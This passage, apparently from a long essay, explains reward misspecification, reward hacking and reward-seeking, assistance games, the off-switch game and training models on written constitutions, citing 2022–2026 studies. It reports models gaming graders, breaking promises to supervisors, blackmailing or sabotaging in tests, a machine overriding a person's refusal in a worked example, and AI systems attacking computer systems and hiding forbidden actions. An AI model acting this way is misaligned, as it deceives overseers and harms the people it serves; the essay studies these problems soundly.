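To see why, suppose the machine chooses the state with the highest reward among all possible states that are at least as good for the man as $u$. Moving a little of his time from friendship to income gives another possible state with a higher reward, so this new state must be worse for him than $u$. A machine that maximises its reward must therefore choose a state that is worse for him than $u$.

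Giving the reward diminishing returns doesn't prevent this, since the reward in the example already has them. But the theorem's other conditions can fail. If friendship couldn't drop below zero, the man would end up with 17.5, which is worse than where he started but not catastrophic. If loneliness made him ill, neglecting his friends would at some point stop improving his health. The theorem rules this out by assuming that less friendship always makes room for more health.

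*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares gaps in a reward function to gaps in a contract, and argues that they are fundamental, not just the result of poor engineering. An employment contract can't mention everything the employer cares about, but it still works, partly because employees take into account what their community considers wrong. A machine with only a reward function has no such norms to guide it.

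### Omissions, gamed measurements and reward-seeking

The reward function itself is wrong because it omits the man's friendships. A machine that maximised it would ruin his life even if it really did improve his income and health.

A machine can also raise a measurement without improving what the measurement stands for. If the reward function uses the man's step count as a measure of his health, the machine could raise the count by strapping the step counter to his dog. Adding friendship to the reward function wouldn't prevent this. Raising a measurement in this way is called reward hacking, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

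A trained machine may also come to aim at reward itself, meaning whatever it believes its grader will score highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Such a machine would look after the man's friendships only while it believed somebody was scoring them. A machine can hack its reward without being a reward-seeker, for instance if it has simply learned to skip difficult tests.

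It is very hard to write an imperfect reward that nobody could exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes work on "unhackable" rewards by Joar Skalse and colleagues in 2022. A stand-in for the true reward is unhackable if no change of policy raises the stand-in while lowering the true reward. Apart from trivial cases, this requires the two to rank policies in the same order. But the result doesn't establish how much optimisation it takes before an imperfect reward does harm.

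### Too much optimisation of a learned reward

Leo Gao and colleagues measured this for chatbots in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its judgements, and optimised a chatbot to score highly on those. The chatbot's gold score rose and then fell. They point out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy examples produce very similar curves.

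For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its data. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5, and is back to zero when $d$ is 12.2. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

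Aouad and colleagues worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. They prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original chatbot, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\ln(pM)$, further optimisation brings no more gain and may do harm. More data raises the maximum gain very slowly. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37 per cent.

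They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, they picked the answer with the highest learned score from up to 8,192. With the smallest reward model, a formula based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57 per cent for one proportional to $M$. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the experiment supports sharply diminishing returns more strongly than it supports the square root. The gold model was also a machine, and the researchers only chose among answers the original chatbot had already written. Training a chatbot against the learned reward could produce answers that exploit it in ways those samples don't.

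### Models that side with the grader

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that pursues a high score and a model that pursues the task itself behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models were taught about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while its leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted tasks finished at any cost. They reversed the leadership's preference too because a model that aims to help might otherwise have treated the grader's preference as evidence of what users or developers wanted.

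Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could complete the task only with that tool. The researchers tried this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
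| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore much more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A safety test that rewarded honesty would have made the late version look like the better model.

The researchers found a similar trend for harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The method also gave mostly correct answers for three models that the researchers had trained, one each to please the grader, users and leadership. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

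In a further test, training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the increase was only from 2 to 15. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the o3 result with the open model Olmo 3, but the effect did not appear. This was a single course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

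Training can spread a trait that the reward doesn't mention. According to Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the average level $T$ of a trait in a model's answers changes at each training step by

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. Biologists use the same equation for natural selection. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and that 80 per cent of those are correct, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. If a training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8, the share that agree with the hint rises from 50 to 56 per cent, although the reward is only for being correct.

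Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with hints, rewarding only correct answers. When at least half the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. The reward described the task correctly, so the problem was what the model had learned from it.

Reward-seeking may spread in a similar way, because finding out what the grader rewards is useful in almost any task. In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model,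 where reward-seeking takes over if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. If this is right, adding more kinds of task to stop a model from learning narrow tricks could teach it reward-seeking instead.

Bad behaviour learned from an incomplete reward function may stay within graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

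### When an approximate reward is good enough

Most people who use an imperfect reward limit how far they maximise it and revise it over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their result no longer holds if the machine must leave the omitted attributes as they are, because every gain in its reward is then a real gain. But this rule would also prevent any improvement for the man with four units of friendship, because his levels already add up to 6 and his income and health are already balanced. In practice, the machine would also need to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down.

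Correcting the reward along the way is more promising. At each step, the person can reward whatever would benefit them most. For the man, this means rewarding income and health until all three levels reach 2, then stopping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such steps are sure to help if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often the person can respond, and doesn't interfere with the corrections. If it may waste resources, the only policy sure to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. They also show that combining corrections with protection for the attributes each reward leaves out can lead to the best possible state. But this assumes that the person notices what is being lost and can get it back. The man might take a year to realise that nobody calls him any more, and by then he may be unable to revive some of his friendships.

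Diminishing returns do help if the machine is penalised for acting. Suppose it loses 1.73 units of reward for each unit by which it raises income or health. It will stop when both reach 2, the levels at which the man is best off. With a penalty of 1, he ends up at 19.6, barely better than the 19.4 he started with, and with a penalty of 0.5 he ends up at −1.5. To set the right penalty, somebody would have to know how much he values friendship, which is the information the reward lacks.

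Approximate rewards work best in narrow tasks, where there is less to leave out. A program that recommends routes can make someone late, but it can't sacrifice their friendships for a higher reward. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, an opinion piece for Social Europe, recommends limiting models to clearly defined fields and using simpler measures that are harder to game. This is sensible advice for tasks like legal research, but it doesn't help someone who wants a machine to improve their life in general.

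A reward may not have to cover everything, even in broader tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a little training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking in other areas. This is good evidence that desirable behaviour can spread beyond the cases developers reward, just as undesirable behaviour can.

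Some recent models also rarely cheat in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives reward hacking rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates show that reward hacking isn't inevitable, but they don't rule out reward-seeking, since a reward-seeker would also behave well if it thought the grader was looking for cheating.

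The best evidence against this worry comes from real use. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production.

### Finding the limit

Researchers could look for the point where an approximate reward stops being adequate by measuring what it leaves out. They might have AI assistants plan people's weeks for six months, with a reward for income and health, and randomly vary how many plans each assistant compares before choosing one. Participants would regularly rate their lives as a whole and describe anything that had got worse, and the assistants would never see the answers. Open questions matter because a questionnaire about friendship would only catch an omission the researchers had already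 thought of.

If people's ratings kept rising with the number of plans, the reward would be adequate at least up to the largest number tested. If the ratings peaked at 50 plans and then fell while income and health kept improving, the limit for that assistant would be about 50. A more capable assistant might reach the same point with fewer plans, so the researchers would need to repeat the trial with each new model. They would also need to follow people beyond the six months, in case the damage to their friendships took longer to show.

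Corrections to the reward need a separate test. After adding friendship, the researchers could compare the plans the assistant makes when it believes they will be scored with those it makes when it believes they won't. If it makes time for people's friends only when it expects a score, adding friendship hasn't fixed the problem.

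## Can an AI serve human values without a finished reward function?

Nobody can give a machine a complete reward function for a human life, and a machine that maximises an incomplete one can ruin the life it was meant to improve. Stuart Russell, who proposed inverse reinforcement learning, therefore thinks developers should stop giving machines a fixed reward. He proposes a machine whose only goal is to maximise the person's reward, but which starts out uncertain what that reward is. Everything the person does or says, including an order to stop, is evidence about that reward.

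### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe it as a decision process with two players. At each step the human acts, the robot sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward,

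$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem after every human action. A solution is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, that maximizes expected return.

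In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game they can also act to be understood. A man who often buys soup because the counter is close might walk to the curry counter while the robot is learning, to show that he prefers curry. The robot has a reason to ask questions, because a better estimate of $\theta$ leads to a higher reward for both of them.

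### Inverse reward design

A reward function that somebody has written down can also serve as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, assumes that a designer picks a reward function because it leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer has in mind. If $r$ is the true reward and $\tilde r$ is the one the designer wrote, then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto e^{\beta V_r(\tilde r)},$$

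where $V_r(\tilde r)$ is how much true reward a machine would earn in those situations by maximising $\tilde r$.

Suppose the man whose reward function counted his income and health but not his friendships tried it out only on plans that left his friendships alone. A true weight of 0 on friendship and a true weight of 5 would then explain what he wrote equally well, so the machine keeps both possibilities open. Later it finds one plan that raises his income by 4 but reduces his friendship by one unit, and another that raises his income by 3 with no loss. His reward function scores the first plan 4 and the second 3. But the first plan's true value is either 4 or −1, depending on the weight. If the two weights are equally likely, that averages 1.5, which is less than 3, so the machine chooses the second plan.

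This only works if at least one candidate reward function includes friendship. If they all cover only income and health, the machine will assign zero probability to friendship mattering. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the formula also assumes Boltzmann rationality again, this time in the designer. It allows for random errors in writing a reward function, but not for a designer who always overweights whatever is easy to measure.

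### The off-switch game

A machine that is uncertain about the reward can have a reason to let people switch it off, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 with the off-switch game. Suppose a machine has a plan with a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to a man and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. It can carry out the plan, which has an expected value of $6 - 4 = 2$, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell the man about the plan and let him decide whether to switch it off.

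If he always judges correctly, he allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to him is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If he is wrong 20 per cent of the time, he sometimes stops a good plan and sometimes allows a bad one:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 4.$$

| How often the man is wrong | Act without asking | Defer to him | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
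| Never | 2 | 6 | Defer |
| 20% of the time | 2 | 4 | Defer |
| 45% of the time | 2 | 1.5 | Act |

More generally, if the plan is good with probability $p$ and the man is wrong with probability $e$, acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$ and deferring is worth $10(p - e)$. Deferring beats acting only when $e < 1 - p$, that is, when the man is less likely to be wrong about the plan than the machine is. A machine that is 95 per cent sure of its plan will therefore not defer to anyone who is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

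That is sensible if the machine's confidence is justified. But a machine whose model of human values leaves out friendship could be highly confident in a terrible plan, and would then treat the man's objections as mistakes.

The machine also needs an estimate of how often the person's decisions go against what he really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't supply this, so the machine has to assume a rate, and that assumption can determine whether he can stop it. Suppose the machine plans to hide a smoker's cigarettes and puts the probability that the plan is good at 60 per cent, but the smoker says no. If the machine assumes that he is wrong 20 per cent of the time, his answer lowers the probability to 27 per cent, and the machine should obey. If it assumes 45 per cent, the probability falls only to 55 per cent, and the machine should hide them anyway.

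### A robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the same thing can happen in a simple game. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. The next block can go on top or at the side if the person wants an L, but only at the side if they want the other shape.

Suppose the robot starts out 70 per cent sure that the person wants an L, when in fact they want the other shape. They put a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone who wanted an L would do this half the time, so the probability of the other shape rises from 30 per cent to

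$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 46\%.$$

An L is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and finishes an L. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have finished an L too. Neither move gets the person the shape they want, and this is true whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of an L. Assuming people are more rational doesn't help, because both moves are perfectly rational for someone who wants an L.

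Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted an L would put the block on top, because that move leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible teamwork in games where each goal can be matched with its own action in this way. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

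This replaces one assumption about people with another. Someone who wants an L and puts a block at the side without thinking will now get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. That answer is convincing for blocks, because people can learn in a few games how the robot interprets their moves, but less convincing for a decision that someone makes once, like leaving a job at 58.

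Even when people are cooperative, an assistance game is hard to play well. With ten possible preferences, ten human actions and ten assistant actions, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for playing such a game repeatedly. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists think are different are the same.

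Learning is also slow. Up to logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand.

The guarantee assumes that the person knows what they want in every round and follows a particular learning algorithm, and that the assistant sees how much reward each round brought. It allows preferences to change, but not in response to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences do respond to earlier rounds. So the guarantee doesn't cover someone like Bob, whose tastes changed because of the videos an AI showed him.

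### Uncertain which, or uncertain whether

A machine in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function a person has, but assumes they have one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if values have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, the function the machine is estimating doesn't exist. Suppose a woman finds neither banking nor design the better career. The machine will assign a probability to her preferring each one, then treat her choice as evidence of which she preferred all along.

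This is a good objection to the standard model, but Russell's main idea could still hold. Some of the machine's hypotheses could be sets of utility functions that leave the two careers unranked. A machine that gave weight to those hypotheses would have a reason to leave the choice to her, although this would make an already difficult calculation harder.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid the problem by not estimating what people want at all. Their machine protects people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. For each possible goal $g$, let $C_g$ be the probability that the person reaches it, discounted for delay. With the exponent that Heitzig and Potham suggest, the person's power is

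$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2.$$

If the woman of 58 can be sure of keeping her job or caring for her mother, whichever she wants, she has $\log_2 2 = 1$ unit of power. If she leaves her job and her chance of returning to work falls to 8 per cent, she has about 0.01 units. A machine with this objective would try to keep the job open for her without first finding out how much she wants it. When it adds up different people's power, it gives the most weight to those who have the least. Heitzig and Potham argue that such a machine would also tend to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes.

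So far this is a theory, with testing left to a companion paper. The machine doesn't need to work out which goal a person has, but it still needs a model of how people with a given goal behave, including their mistakes. A more basic difficulty is that the formula counts every goal equally, so ten new holiday destinations would add more to the woman's power than one chance to be with her mother.

### Norms for a role

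Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think AI should aim to match someone's preferences. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale, which seems true of choosing a route. For broader tasks, they think an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, much as a good solicitor serves clients without knowing how they rank everything they care about.

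If the woman of 58 asked such an assistant whether to leave her job, it could tell her how rarely women her age find new work, suggest asking for leave, keep her mother's medical details private and not push her either way. It wouldn't need to estimate what a year of care is worth to her. Her mother and her employer could probably accept these norms too, even though all three want different things.

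This is also an alternative to adding up everyone's preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say is intractable and rewards dishonesty. If a machine chooses a holiday for two sisters by adding up how strongly each says she wants each option, both have a reason to exaggerate, which they wouldn't have if they agreed to take turns choosing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also change what developers ask people about AI answers. Current methods tend to treat a judgement about one norm as an overall preference. Someone might enjoy a flattering review of their novel more than a critical one but still judge the critical one more honest. An assistant that is meant to be honest should learn from the judgement about honesty.

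People may agree only on norms that are too vague to apply. The mother may want the assistant to keep quiet about her falls, while her daughter wants to know about them. They might both accept that it should report only dangerous falls, but somebody would still have to decide which falls are dangerous. People with little bargaining power may also agree to norms that serve them badly.

### What a good assistant leaves open

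An assistant could follow all of its norms and still not help anyone live well. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of AI safety as a whole. They compare it to psychology during most of the twentieth century, which learned a great deal about mental illness but couldn't determine from its measures what a good life is. They want AI systems that actively support flourishing, which in current research includes health, purpose, character and close relationships.

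Laukkonen and colleagues take the danger of paternalism seriously. They distinguish guidance that a person has consented to from goals that somebody else imposes, and they don't want a system to treat well-being as a single quantity to maximise. In their view, people should decide for themselves what the system helps them with, and may choose one that simply follows instructions.

Consent helps in some of the cases that are hardest for a fixed reward function. The student who hopes to come to love classical music can't yet say what is good about it, but she can ask a machine to keep her listening for a year. Consent helps less with Diana, who wants nudges to exercise when she has energy and not when she is tired. If she agrees to them on a good day and withdraws her consent on a bad one, the machine again has to decide whether to follow her earlier choice or her current one.

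A defender of role-based norms could reply that an assistant should leave these questions open because they are for the person to answer. That seems right when the woman asks for information about jobs. But if she asks what she should do with the rest of her life, even the assistant's choice of what to mention first will reflect some view of what matters.

### Principles in words

AI companies have come closest to putting norms for an assistant into practice. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. These documents use words like "helpful" and "harmless" without defining them as quantities. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, leading researchers were debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values, but models now get much of that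 understanding from the human writing they are trained on.

Understanding a principle doesn't guarantee acting on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text, then put it in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

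| Training text | Tokens | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the text with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting, because the advice was much less like the test than the other texts. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on situations like those in the test. This is good evidence that a model can learn something more general than which actions to avoid. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

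In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed people less, so the training had done more than make them memorise the text.

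But in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) judged in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

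The two accounts are more compatible than they first seem. Kutasov and colleagues also found that examples of good behaviour without much reasoning had little effect, even on very similar situations. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, which suggests it had partly learned how a character called Claude acts. Their better results come from a few invented scenarios, and they say they can't rule out others in which Claude would do harm. OpenAI likewise says a central research question is how well its measurements, which include tests of the Model Spec, carry over to unfamiliar situations.

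### The reward behind the principles

Training a model on principles written in words still involves reward. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) note that developers typically train models on a constitution by giving them a reward for each rule. An AI judge decides whether an answer breaks the rule, and the model can learn to get the judge's approval without following the rule, just as it can exploit any other reward.

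The judges are also inconsistent. In one example, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI says that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this answer broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was shown only that rule, but found no violation when it was shown the whole Model Spec, which contains the same rule. Liao and colleagues found that when a judge's verdicts conflict in this way, the judge is almost always more lenient when the rule is part of a longer list. The inconsistency grows with the length of the list. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but training it to be consistent and making the rules clearer did.

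Kutasov and colleagues say developers who teach a model principles still need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. They don't claim that teaching principles would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards if training encouraged it.

A reward for following principles scores the assistant's conduct rather than a person's life, so nobody has to put a number on a friendship or a year of care. A mistake in that reward could still make the assistant dishonest or careless, but the assistant isn't trying to maximize a score for the person's life.

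The principles can't specify how to weigh them against each other in every case. If the smoker asks an assistant to order his cigarettes, respect for his choices counts in favour and concern for his health counts against. A constitution can include both principles and a requirement to use good judgement. The assistant's answer then depends on how it has learned to balance them, which nobody has written down, and on whether it interprets his request as what he wants or as a mistake.
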